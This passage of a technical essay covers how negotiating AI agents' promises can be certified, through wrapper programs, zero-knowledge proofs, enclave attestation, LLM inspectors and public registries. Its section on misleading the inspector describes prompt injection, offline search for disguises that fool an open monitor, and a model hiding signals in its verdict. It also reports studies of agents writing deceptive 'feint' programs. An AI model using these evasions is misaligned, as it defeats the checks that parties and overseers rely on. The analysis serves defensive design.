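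- She could prove that the committed model and instructions produced a given reply. A reply of 200 tokens would take a little over two minutes at the rate reported for Gemma 3.
- She could prove that the model accepted, say, 990 of 1,000 suitable test offers.
- For a single reply, she could prove that either the offer was below the floor or the reply was an acceptance, provided that both sides had agreed on the exact form of an offer and an acceptance.

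She could not currently prove the promise itself. There are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token messages with a vocabulary of 50,000, and any part of a message may affect the model's response. Each of PANDA's regions is a small box around one input, and a box around the numbers that encode "I'll pay 650" may not contain the numbers for "650, but you cover the shipping". Even with a far more powerful method, someone would first have to define which messages count as an offer above the floor. The largest network PANDA has handled is also nearly 3,000 times smaller than a model with eight billion weights.

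The promise is also weaker than it sounds, because an agent with a floor of a billion would keep it without ever selling anything. The owner should therefore also prove that the floor is no higher than some public figure, say 700. She can do this with the digit-by-digit method for hidden prices.

### A small program around the model

Instead of proving something about the model, the owner could take the promise out of its hands. The following design puts a *wrapper*, a short conventional program, between the model and the other side:

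1. The buyer enters each offer as a whole number in a fixed field. Any other text goes to the model as conversation.
2. If the number is at or above the committed floor, the wrapper accepts, whatever the model would have said.
3. If it is lower, the wrapper refuses and proves in zero knowledge that the floor is higher than the offer. The model can then write a reply.

The proof of refusal is the same one that a seller with a hidden price gives when the price is too high. For prices up to 1,023, it involves only ten binary digits, so it takes a tiny fraction of the computation an inference proof needs. The proof doesn't involve the model, so the owner can replace the model without proving anything new, and a hidden flaw in the weights can't break the promise. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the wrapper could be the Reciprocator's two-entry table. For promises that unfold over time, such as eventually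 answering every valid offer, the wrapper could be a set of simple rules of the kind Berrang and colleagues can check.

The wrapper only works if the model cannot bypass it. A model with its own access to email or a bank account could make a separate deal. The two sides can address this by agreeing that only moves made through the wrapper count and that a refusal without a valid proof counts as an acceptance. A smart contract could enforce these rules.

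The guarantee does not cover the conversation, so the model could still reveal the price floor, mislead the buyer about the item or talk him into a higher offer.

This promise is also a poor one for a seller to make. A buyer who knows that the agent accepts any offer at or above its floor can offer 500, then 501, and so on until he buys the item for 600, even if it is worth 900 to him. The owner could limit the number of offers or commit to a floor near the price she hopes for. Better cryptography would not solve the problem, because it comes from the commitment she chose.

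A wrapper can enforce only what its rules can express. "Refund the buyer if the goods are faulty" depends on a judgement about photographs and messages, which a short program can't make. The wrapper could use a committed network to make that judgement and require an inference proof for each decision, but the proof would show only which network made the decision, not that the decision was good. For a large model, the proof would also be slow to generate, and running the model in an enclave instead would take much less computation.

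## A language model as inspector inside sealed hardware

A promise such as "refund the buyer if the goods are faulty" needs judgement, so neither a short wrapper program nor a formal proof can cover it. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, propose leaving that judgement to a machine-learning model that both sides trust. The model runs in a closed environment, reads each side's private data, and returns an answer in a form both sides agreed on beforehand.

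Their simplest example is two people who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. They agree on a model, a prompt that asks it to compare two numbers, a rule that each input is a whole number, and a rule that the only possible outputs are "first" and "second". Cryptography already solves this problem. The proposal is useful for questions that nobody can turn into a circuit:

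- Several research groups want to know whether their projects overlap, without showing each other their plans.
- A regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' data unsafely, and the company doesn't want to show its code.
- A user wants some assurance about a program whose owner keeps part of the code private. A public model reads the private part and reports whether it breaks the user's requirements.

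The last of these is close to certifying an agent's commitments. The 2025 Schneier on Security post about the proposal, *AIs as Trusted Third Parties*, adds the question of which of two business plans is the riskier investment.

Shumailov and colleagues set three conditions. The model must be *stateless*, keeping nothing between sessions. The system must have *explicit information flow control*, meaning fixed rules about what goes in and out, and users must be able to verify that the agreed model, prompt and rules are in force. Finally, the model must be trustworthy and good enough at the task. They say current technology only partly meets these conditions, and that its guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography, which rest on well-studied mathematical problems.

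The model has an advantage over a human confidant like Böttiger, who remembered Goethe's price and could write letters. A model with no memory and no outside connection can leak a secret only through its answer, and the two sides can limit what the answer may contain. They can also test the model in their own laboratories first, according to a post on Schneier on Security, although the post calls the whole idea "mostly science fiction" for now.

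### What attestation proves

Current versions of the idea run the model in an enclave and rely on attestation to show which code is running there. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, give the formula

σ = Sign(Hash(code), nonce).

The *hash* is a short fingerprint of the code, which changes completely if anyone alters a single character. The *nonce* is a random number that the verifier picks for this request. The exchange goes as follows:

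1. The verifier sends the nonce.
2. The chip, which computed the fingerprint as it loaded the code, signs the fingerprint and the nonce with its secret attestation key.
3. The verifier checks the signature against certificates that lead back to the chip's manufacturer.
4. She compares the fingerprint with that of the code she has reviewed.

The nonce prevents the machine's owner from replaying an old signature. The two ends also need an encrypted channel that nobody else can read. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) describes such a channel for a private chat with a model. The user's computer and the enclave agree on a shared secret, the enclave proves that it is a genuine Nvidia H100 chip in its confidential mode, and both sides then encrypt and sign every message.

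A valid signature shows that a genuine chip loaded exactly this code, but not that the code is harmless. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) gives the example of a user who runs a personal assistant in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. The attestation is valid, but the assistant sends its questions to Anthropic's model over the internet, so Anthropic's servers receive the user's data. Someone therefore has to read the code. For this reason, Shumailov and colleagues say that running their design in enclaves restricts it in practice to open models and open-source software.

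A language model sealed inside secure hardware can still leak secrets if it gives long answers. Duddu and He built and tested a system of this kind and found that a model in an enclave can repeat its secret inputs when asked the right questions. They trained the model to resist such questions and added a monitor that rewrites any answer containing sensitive information. These measures lowered the model's performance on unrelated tasks by less than six percentage points. They are much less necessary for an inspector that can only answer "pass" or "fail".

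Running a model in an enclave is also slower and more expensive. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes safety tests of models inside Amazon's enclaves. The tests cost 2.2 times as much as running the same model on an ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as on a graphics processor. Newer enclaves can include graphics processors, but Gloria Z notes that the strongest models are too large for a single one. The inspector will therefore often be a weaker model than the agent it inspects.

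### The auditor in a box

A 2026 prototype called "auditor in a box" puts these parts together. Its developers designed it mainly for AI companies that monitor customers' chats for misuse, where a customer wants to be sure that the company looks for nothing else. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring*, as the short form of the title runs, sets out the protocol, and the prototype carries it out in these steps:

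1. *Plan.* The two sides negotiate a plan that lists the inputs, every computing step and the outputs. A step is either ordinary program code or a question to a named open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Both sides sign the plan, including the exact wording of each question.
2. *Attestation.* Each side checks that the enclave is running the published auditor program.
3. *Inputs.* Each side encrypts its private data with the enclave's public key and sends it in.
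4. *Judgement.* The enclave decrypts the data and carries out the signed steps, and the model answers the questions.
5. *Release.* A fixed filter, written as ordinary code, releases only what the plan allows, which can be a single bit.

A confused or malicious model may give the wrong answer, but the filter prevents it from sending out more than one bit per run. In the monitoring example, the enclave also refuses any question outside the agreed scope, and *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* requires new signatures from both sides to change that scope.

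This closes a gap in the encrypted-code protocol, because each side has read and signed the question. An agent still has to limit how many plans it signs, since the one-bit answers together reveal more of its policy.

The prototype uses one neutral reader, whereas DiGiovanni and Clifton's sealed box holds a copy of each agent. With a neutral reader, the agents don't have to expose their weights to each other, but they do have to agree on which reader to use.

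### A plan for a negotiating agent

Suppose the seller's agent from the previous section, with a wrapper enforcing its floor price of 600, is negotiating with a buyer's agent. The buyer and the seller each fear that the other's agent will invent rival offers in conversation to get a better price, and each is willing to promise honesty if the other does. The following plan is an illustration and does not come from the prototype.

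| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Input | The agent's instructions, code and stored data, and a long random string |
| Fixed code | Compute a fingerprint of the whole package, and strip comments from the code |
| Question to the model | If the other agent's verdict is "pass", does anything here tell or allow this agent to mention an offer it has not received? |
| Output | "Pass" or "fail", with the fingerprint, signed by the enclave |

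Without the random string, a buyer who could guess the rest of the package could find the floor price by trying every price from 1 to 1,000 until the fingerprint matched. In the question, the other agent's "pass" is a label, as in the four-program game, so the definition is not circular. The plan has to withhold both verdicts until both inspections are complete.

A pass would mean that the named model, when asked this question about this package, answered no. It would not quite mean that the agent will be honest:

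- *The agent may ignore its instructions.* The inspector can read the instructions and code but not, in any useful sense, the language model's weights, a problem that Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, call a "representational bottleneck". The enclave could also run the agent through sample negotiations and have the inspector read the transcripts, with the usual risk that the agent recognises the test.
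- *The seller may run a different package.* To bind the verdict, the agent itself could run in an enclave whose attestation includes the same fingerprint. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) uses attestation in a similar way. Users can check that a declared safety filter processed an agent's reply, while the developer keeps the rest of the agent private.
- *The seller may have a second agent.* A verdict on one package cannot show that no other agent, or human colleague, is telling the buyer about imaginary offers. For audits of AI companies, the prototype's developers suggest that outside auditors with wider access return periodically to look for activity the box doesn't see. Two traders who meet once are unlikely to arrange that.

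The seller also chooses what to send. A commenter on the prototype worried that this makes tampering too easy and suggested that the box query the owner's systems directly.

### How well language models read programs

Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, implies that no inspector can correctly answer every non-trivial question about what a program does for all possible programs. Lin and colleagues therefore propose using language models as "approximate interpreters", which will sometimes be wrong.

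Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, measured how often a language model can correctly predict a program's behavior from its code. They took 239 programs from a public research library, all written by people to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A model read each program and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers then ran the program to check the prediction.

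Some models might recognise a famous strategy by its name, so Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also tested two disguised versions of the code. The masked version had meaningless class names and no comments. The obfuscated version had random strings in place of all names. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for some of the models. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked the models in the first four rows to reason step by step, and the last two models do so by default.

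| Model | Original code | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1 | 75.1 | 65.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7 | 85.9 | 83.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |

Step-by-step reasoning helped weaker models a great deal. Mistral Small got 40.2% of the original programs right without it and 79.7% with it. All the models did worse on programs that make random choices.

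Errors at this rate would not ruin cooperation in the four-program game. Suppose each verdict is independently wrong with probability e. Two Reciprocators then earn 3 if both pass inspection, 5 and 0 if only one does, and 1 if both fail, for an average of 3 − e − e². A Defector facing a Reciprocator averages 1 + 4e. At o4-mini's error rate on obfuscated code, about 16%, the averages are 2.81 and 1.64. Defecting earns a higher average only when the inspector is wrong more than about 37% of the time.

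That calculation favors the inspector in two ways. The people who wrote these programs presumably weren't trying to mislead a reader, as someone seeking an undeserved pass would be. The benchmark's question is also narrow, since a program that defects from the eleventh round on counts as cooperative. For any program without randomness, an inspector in an enclave could answer that question perfectly by running the program for ten rounds, as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did to get their answers, so a language model is worth using only when running the code doesn't settle the matter.

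An experiment by Shumailov and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, a thousand random networks of 5 to 25 points, each with a proposed colouring in three colours, and asked it to check that no two connected points shared a colour. Only 35% of its answers were right. When it approved a colouring it was correct 83% of the time, but it approved only 14% of the valid ones. If an inspector rejected 86% of honest programs, two Reciprocators would get about 1.4 each, barely more than they would get from mutual defection. The model more often wrote a correct program to do the checking, so the inspector should probably write and run tests wherever it can and use its own judgement only for the rest. Newer models are much stronger, so these figures should not be taken as a limit.

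Models can also write programs meant to deceive. In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of Kimi K2 write programs for two repeated games, the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game in which players collected coins on a grid. Over ten rounds of play, each agent could read the other's previous program. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped.

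"Feints", code that seemed designed mainly to mislead its reader, were common only among the agents instructed to deceive. These agents didn't do much better than their opponents. In simulations of how a mixed population would evolve, the plain score-maximisers took over in the coin game, while in the Prisoner's Dilemma either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could become dominant, depending on the starting mix. Another language model, GPT-4o, identified the feints with the help of each agent's own honest description of its strategy, which an inspector would not have.

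An owner's description of an agent can be honest and still be wrong. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) had models write each strategy in words and then translate it into code. The researchers deliberately kept programs with mistaken strategic logic, as long as they ran. An inspector that reads only the owner's summary would miss such mistakes, so the plan should give the model the code itself.

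Lin and colleagues used the same reading skill for a different purpose. Their system gives a language model the other player's code and has it write, test and improve a program that responds as well as possible. It worked on several simple coordination games and on a task in which agents gather food together. An opponent with this skill and access to an agent's full code would be well placed to exploit the agent, which is why the model that reads the code is confined to sealed hardware.

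### Misleading the inspector

Both sides can examine an open model, which means either can also practise against it. The owner of a dishonest agent can download the inspector and test as many disguises as she likes. If one disguise in a thousand gets past the model, about 3,000 attempts give her a 95% chance of finding one that works, and she submits only that one. An inspector that catches 99.9% of disguised packages could therefore still approve nearly all of those actually submitted.

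The disguise might be a *prompt injection*, text in the package that the model takes as an instruction, such as a note saying that a reviewer has already approved the file. Stripping comments and renaming everything in the code removes many places to hide such a note. Judging by the results above, this would lower a good model's accuracy by only a few points. The agent's written instructions are harder to clean, because the inspector has to read them unaltered. The prototype's developers also suggest checking for injections separately and treating any confirmed one as misconduct that could lead to a lawsuit.

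Another defence, borrowed from the warhead inspection, is for the enclave to pick the model and wording at random after the owner has fixed her package. The plan could list 20 combinations to pick from. A disguise that fools only one of them would then pass 5% of the time, which lowers a Defector's average to 1.2. This defence helps less if the same disguise fools many models.

A closed model is harder to practise against, but at least one side has to trust it blindly. The commenter who worried about tampering also pointed out that such a model could hide a signal in its verdict. In his example, a model inspecting an AI company looks for a secret training technique and makes a false accusation if it finds one. The accusation fails on appeal, but by then the model's maker has learned the secret. The filter does not stop this, because the verdict is still one bit.

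He proposes a panel of five models from five auditing firms in five countries, with a gate that releases only the majority verdict. Three models would have to collude to control every verdict, but a single dishonest model can still decide the result when the other four split evenly. If each of the four is independently wrong 12% of the time, this happens in about 7% of cases. Under the same assumption, a panel of five honest models would be wrong about 1.4% of the time, compared with 12% for a single model, although models trained on similar data probably share many of their errors.

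### Appeals against wrong verdicts

An honest agent that fails inspection needs a way to clear itself. The prototype's developers observe that a wrong accusation can be rebutted because some fact shows it is wrong. The accused party gets a fixed time to send that fact into the enclave, or to propose a differently worded question that the other side accepts as equivalent. The model then judges the appeal inside the enclave, under prompts that both sides have signed. The developers argue that this allows the inspector to be strict, since appeals can correct the extra false fails.

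A cheat could keep appealing until something works. The design therefore gives each plan a public ledger. The box can add entries to it, but nobody can remove them. The ledger records every failed inspection and every appeal, and when an appeal succeeds, a model in the enclave adds a summary of a few words, such as "Corrected a misspelled name." The ledger should show many more rejections for a cheat than for an honest party, who should need only an occasional correction.

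The ledger has weaknesses in this setting. It can't record practice runs on a cheat's own computer. No one appeals a false pass, because the party that benefits has no reason to and the other party doesn't know about it. An honest owner who rewrites her agent's instructions three times to satisfy an overly strict model will leave a record much like a cheat's.

The summaries also partly undo the one-bit limit. Six words chosen freely from a list of 4,096 can carry 72 bits, more than enough to reveal a price limit, and the agent's owner doesn't control what the model writes. Having the model choose from a short fixed list of reasons would be safer.

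### Broken enclaves

All of this assumes that the enclave's contents stay secret and that its signature is genuine. Since 2025, researchers have published several attacks that break both assumptions on widely used server chips. Intel's SGX seals a single application, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each seal a whole virtual machine.

| Attack | What it broke | Physical access needed |
|---|---|---|
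| WireTap (2025) | Secrets protected by Intel SGX, including attestation keys | Yes |
| Battering RAM (2025) | The same, with the ability to alter protected memory | Yes |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Keys protected by Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP on newer machines | Yes |
| Software attack on AMD's EPYC Milan (2026) | The secret seed behind a chip's attestation key | No |

Intel describes the first two attacks, and *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes the last. According to SC Media, the TEE.fail attack used cheap, off-the-shelf electronics, and the keys obtained could also undermine Nvidia's protection for AI workloads on graphics processors.

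A stolen attestation key is about the worst failure this design could have. Whoever holds the key can sign a statement that the agreed auditor is running in a genuine enclave while running something else on an ordinary computer. They could then read every package that arrives and issue any verdict, and the other side's checks would all still pass.

SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue mitigations for TEE.fail, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that its products do not promise to resist physical attacks of this type. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that protection against someone with physical access is exactly what enclaves are for. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) likewise argues that enclave designers should account for physical attackers.

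So when two agents negotiate, neither owner should host the sealed hardware. A large cloud company with no interest in the deal is a better host, but the agents then have to trust that company as well as the chipmaker, and they need to know that the enclave is in its building. Ordinary attestation identifies the chip but gives little information about its location. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes evidence that an enclave is running in a particular data centre, and *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* also argues that location matters.

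Running the inspection on chips from two manufacturers and accepting a pass only if both agree would make verdicts harder to forge, but a thief could then steal the secrets by breaking either chip. The same tradeoff applies to the panel of five models if each runs on a different machine.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system without any digital component that both sides must trust. The system would repeat computations on separate equipment, cross-check the results and physically monitor the machines, and it would switch to zero-knowledge proofs if those become practical. That much equipment and supervision might be worthwhile for auditing AI data centres, but hardly for two agents negotiating a price.

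## Two negotiating agents in one enclave

An enclave can hold the negotiation itself as well as an inspector. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each side send an agent into the same enclave, where the two can show each other everything. The enclave then either carries out the deal they reach or deletes the conversation. The proposal is meant for inventors, who have to reveal an idea to sell it.

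### Why inventors keep quiet

The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a buyer doesn't know what an idea is worth until he has seen it, and by then "he has in effect acquired it without cost" (quoted in *Raziel*, a 2018 paper on private smart contracts). Patents and non-disclosure agreements help only if the inventor can detect misuse and prove it in court. Stephenson and colleagues cite a 2009 study of 1,600 start-ups seeking funding, which found that many deals never happen because founders fear imitation.

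In their model, an idea is worth ω to the buyer. The inventor knows ω, but the buyer knows only that it is equally likely to be anywhere in some range. The inventor could earn a fraction α₀ of that value on her own. She can disclose any part of the idea, and the buyer then either pays for that part or uses it without paying.

Suppose ideas are worth between $0 and $100 million, α₀ is 0.2, and this idea is worth $50 million, so the inventor can earn $10 million alone. If she discloses everything and asks for $30 million, the buyer gains $20 million by paying and $50 million by not paying, so he doesn't pay and she gets nothing. Disclosing only part of the idea has the same problem on a smaller scale, because she loses the 20% she could have earned from whatever she discloses. She therefore discloses nothing, and $40 million of possible gains are lost.

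The model assumes that the buyer won't pay for an idea he hasn't seen. With these numbers, a blind offer of $20 million would be profitable on average, since every inventor would accept it and the average idea is worth $50 million. The assumption makes sense mainly because such an offer would also attract people with nothing to sell, whom the model leaves out. If inventors could earn more than half of an idea's value on their own, no blind price would be profitable even without those people, because it would attract too many weak ideas.

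### The bargain inside the enclave

With an enclave, the game goes as follows:

1. Each side decides whether to send an agent. If either declines, they are back in the unprotected game.
2. The buyer gives his agent a budget, and the inventor gives her agent the idea.
3. Inside the enclave, her agent discloses the idea and the two agents bargain over the price.
4. Each agent accepts or exits.
5. If both accept, the buyer receives the idea and the inventor receives the payment. If either exits, or time runs out, the enclave deletes the session.

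Stephenson and colleagues assume that the agents follow the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule that here gives each side what it could get alone plus half the gain from trading. The inventor's share of the value is then θ = (1 + α₀)/2, which is 0.6 in the example, so the buyer pays $30 million. Each side is $20 million better off than without the enclave.

The main theorem assumes that the agents make no mistakes, serve their owners faithfully and run on hardware secure enough for the idea. If both sides send agents, the only equilibrium is full disclosure at a price of θω. The buyer can't use the idea without paying, so the inventor loses nothing by disclosing it, and the price rises with the value she discloses. It is also an equilibrium for both sides to decline to send agents, because neither can open a session alone, but neither has any reason to decline.

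### How valuable an idea the hardware can protect

Given the recent attacks on enclaves, the assumption of secure hardware is a strong one. Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing the idea between enclaves from several providers, so that only k of them acting together could recover it. The k colluders would split ω between them, and each would suffer a penalty C, mostly lost business, if caught. If the chance of getting caught is p, collusion doesn't pay as long as

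(1 − p) × ω/k ≤ p × C.

The most valuable idea the hardware can protect is therefore worth Φ = kC × p/(1 − p).

Stephenson and colleagues estimate Φ at about $1 billion. They assume that three of five providers would have to collude and that each colluder would face a $7.5 billion penalty, based on forecast profits from the whole enclave business. They put the chance of detecting a single breach at 0.5%, rising to 4.4% for three colluders because larger conspiracies are easier to spot. If a conspiracy were no easier to spot than three separate breaches, Φ would fall to about $340 million. With one provider, it would be about $38 million. They call their assumptions "somewhat ad hoc".

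The estimate looks optimistic for other reasons too:

- The penalty deters only those who would bear it. A technician who would lose $5 million if caught, with the same 0.5% chance of detection, would be deterred only from stealing ideas worth less than about $25,000.
- One breach could expose many ideas at once, so the limit applies to their combined value.
- The buyer's agent has to read the idea, so some enclave will hold all of it unless the agents themselves run as a secure multi-party computation. That would probably be very slow for a language model.

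An inventor whose idea is worth more than Φ, the most value the hardware can protect, discloses and sells only a part worth Φ. If Φ is $20 million and the idea is worth $50 million, she sells that part for $12 million and earns $6 million from the rest on her own. The table compares the outcomes in millions of dollars.

| | Inventor | Buyer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enclave | 10 | 0 | 10 |
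| Enclave protects $20 million | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| Enclave protects the whole idea | 30 | 20 | 50 |

Partial disclosure thus captures 40% of the possible gain, the same as the share of the idea that the hardware can protect. Real ideas can rarely be divided so neatly. For example, the first step of a chemical process may reveal the rest, or be worthless without it.

### Agents that make mistakes

Next, Stephenson and colleagues suppose that the buyer's agent tries to offer θω but misses by a random error, equally likely to be anywhere between −E and E. Two rules limit the effect of this error. The inventor's agent rejects any offer below θω, and the buyer's budget caps the price at what the most valuable possible idea would cost, $60 million in the example.

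The table shows each side's average gain over ideas of all values, calculated from these assumptions, in millions of dollars.

| Largest error (E) | Buyer, no cap | Buyer, with cap | Inventor, with cap | Both, with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 7.6 | 12.4 | 20 |
| 20 | 5 | 5.6 | 14.4 | 20 |
| 40 | 0 | 2.2 | 17.8 | 20 |
| 60 | −5 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Stephenson and colleagues report that the cap raises the error the buyer can tolerate from $40 million to $60 million. But the cap doesn't prevent any deals from failing. Half of all errors are underpayments and every underpayment ends the negotiation, so half of the total gain is lost however small the errors are. They say in their abstract that the two rules "preserve most of the efficiency gains", which overstates the result for this model.

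The buyer's agent can easily compensate for small errors by aiming high. If it is never wrong by more than $10 million, aiming $10 million too high makes every deal go through and raises the buyer's average gain from $7.6 million to $11.1 million. This doesn't work for very large errors. Stephenson and colleagues calculate that when E is twice θ, a small extra payment helps the buyer only if θ is below one half, which never happens in their model.

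Mistakes by the inventor's agent matter less. It may disclose only part of the idea, which makes the deal smaller but still leaves the inventor better off than without the enclave.

A harder problem is that the other side can cause a language model to make mistakes. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), which tests negotiating agents against tactics such as deception and prompt injection, concludes that reaching an agreement does not certify that an agent represented its user faithfully. Telling an agent its budget can also do harm. According to *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), buyers' agents with high budgets often paid more than the retail price, in some cases after disclosing the budget to the seller. It would be safer for the enclave's code to enforce the budget cap without showing it to the agent.

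A buyer might also set a low budget on purpose. In the example, he could cap his agent at $15 million, which the inventor would prefer to the $10 million she can earn alone. If she accepted, he would gain $35 million instead of $20 million. But she could respond by disclosing only half of the idea, which would normally sell for $15 million, and earning $5 million from the other half. He would then gain only $10 million.

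### Enforcing one deal instead of certifying an agent

A certificate about an agent's policy predicts what the agent will do after the inspection. In the NDAI enclave, the inventor doesn't have to know whether the buyer's agent is honest, because a dishonest one can't take the idea out. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, write the release rule as a program of a few lines that runs the negotiation and returns the contract if there is a deal and nothing otherwise. Both sides can read that program in a minute, which nobody can do with a policy stored in billions of weights. Binding is also simpler, because the agents make the deal where the rule applies.

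Certifying that an agent will keep information private would be difficult. In the simulated negotiations of *MAGPIE* (2025), explicit rather than implicit privacy instructions lowered the share of private information that agents leaked by only 4.1 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Inside the enclave, leaked information doesn't reach the other side's owner, but the other agent can still use it in the bargaining.

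Enforcement also covers facts that nobody thought to certify. Stephenson and colleagues give the example of a buyer who receives a proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds on little fuel and assumes it is a forklift, when it is actually an elephant. An agent that had inspected the product would know what else to ask about. For some ideas, even a proof reveals too much. During the Second World War, learning that someone had achieved a controlled nuclear chain reaction would have helped rival programmes, even without any details.

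A buyer's agent can still misjudge the value of goods it has inspected, though. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) points out that a buyer's language model may lack related information that the buyer has. For example, it might pay for a method that the buyer's own laboratory has already discovered. To prevent this, the buyer would have to send that knowledge into the enclave too.

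The enclave can enforce only deals that a program can carry out, such as an exchange of data for money. A promise to behave well over the following months still needs a certificate or some other guarantee. Even after an exchange, the enclave can't stop the buyer from reselling the idea or the inventor from selling her own copy again. As with Hanson's safe, each session can also leak one bit of the buyer's choosing, for instance if his agent exits only when the idea uses a particular method.

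*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) generalises the part of the scheme that deletes information. It studies players who can commit to forgetting by taking an imaginary pill that erases chosen memories, while the other players watch. Enclaves could do the same for software. In one example, a shop sells to the same customer on two days, and his valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the shop remembers him, he sometimes refuses a good price on the first day to avoid a higher one on the second, and the shop earns 0.45 on average over the two days. If it forgets him, it charges 0.5 on both days and earns 0.5 on average. Forgetting has the same effect as a promise not to exploit what the shop learned, but there is no promise that needs certifying.

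They also suggest that two generals could tour each other's bases, negotiate based on what they saw, and then forget it. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's war example, country 2 could then prove its strength without first checking that country 1 had committed not to attack the weak point.

### Trials with language models

*Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024) describes an early simulation of a related idea, in which buyers' agents inspect information and forget whatever they don't buy. Inspecting before buying led to better results. The simulation didn't use secure hardware.

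Bottazzi and Park tried NDAI-style negotiation in the board game Diplomacy, where players negotiate alliances and the secrets are their planned moves. The language models formed fewer and weaker alliances and exchanged fewer messages, although Bottazzi and Park had expected more alliances. They suspected that the models did not recognise when they were protected.

In a test of this, ten models played a seller's agent answering a buyer's question about an invention. Each agent was told whether it was in an enclave, and in some runs it also had a tool that reported a passing or failing attestation. In 2,000 runs, another model scored how much each reply disclosed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The table shows the averages for all ten models and for three of them.

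| | Told no enclave | Told enclave | Enclave, attestation passes | Enclave, attestation fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten models | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

Every model disclosed less when the attestation failed. When it passed, seven models disclosed more and three disclosed less, and average disclosure was almost the same as with the bare claim alone. This behaviour is far from the full disclosure the theorem predicts. The scores are an indirect measure, because a model might also hold back for reasons unrelated to security.

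None of the runs took place in an enclave, and the attestation results were fake. Claude Sonnet 4.6 therefore disclosed most when it was being deceived, and a dishonest host could deceive an agent in the same way. A model receives only text, so it can't distinguish a genuine result from an invented one. The owner is better placed to check the attestation before she sends her agent and the idea into the enclave. She can then instruct the agent to disclose everything.

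*DealProof* is a prototype in which two agents negotiate the sale of a dataset in an Intel enclave. Its agents call an outside model, so the buyer's budget and the seller's minimum price leave the enclave during the negotiation. The personal assistant described earlier has the same gap.

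## A public registry of verdicts on agents

Two agents can share an enclave or an inspector only after they have found each other and agreed to do so. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a draft standard first published in August 2025, is meant for agents that have never met. It defines public registries where an agent can look up a stranger and see what earlier clients and independent checkers recorded. The registries are on Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a ledger that many computers keep jointly so that nobody can quietly change or delete an entry. Contributors from the wallet company MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and the crypto exchange Coinbase wrote the standard.

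### Three registries

Ethereum's specification describes three smart contracts:

- The *identity registry* gives each agent a number, in the form of a token that its owner can sell. The token points to a file that describes the agent and gives the addresses where others can reach it.
- The *reputation registry* stores ratings from clients. In the current version, anyone can rate an agent except its owner and the operators who manage it for the owner.
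- The *validation registry* stores requests for an independent check of an agent's work, and the answers.

The specification lets developers choose how to check an agent and advises them to match the check to the value at risk. Ratings might be enough for an agent that orders pizza, but not for one that makes medical diagnoses.

### One validation request

Suppose that an agent has written a market report and its owner wants a validator to confirm that the agent did the work properly.

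1. The owner puts a file online with everything the validator needs, including the agent's inputs and its output.
2. The owner or an operator sends the registry the validator's address, the agent's number, a link to the file and the file's fingerprint.
3. The validator opens the file, compares it with the fingerprint and checks the work.
4. The validator sends the registry a score from 0 to 100. A validator that only passes or fails uses just those two numbers. It can add a tag and a link to its evidence. The registry accepts an answer only from the address named in the request.
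5. The registry stores the score, and any person or smart contract can look it up by agent or by validator.

| Item | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| Agent's number, validator's address, time of the latest answer | Everyone |
| Fingerprint of the request file | Everyone |
| Score and tag | Everyone |
| Request file | The validator, and anyone else who can open the link |
| Validator's evidence, if any | Anyone who can open the link |

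The standard does not encrypt the request file, so an owner who wants to keep it private has to encrypt it for the validator. The validator still sees everything in it. Like the package given to the auditor in a box, the file needs a long random string to keep others from guessing its contents.

### What each kind of validator certifies

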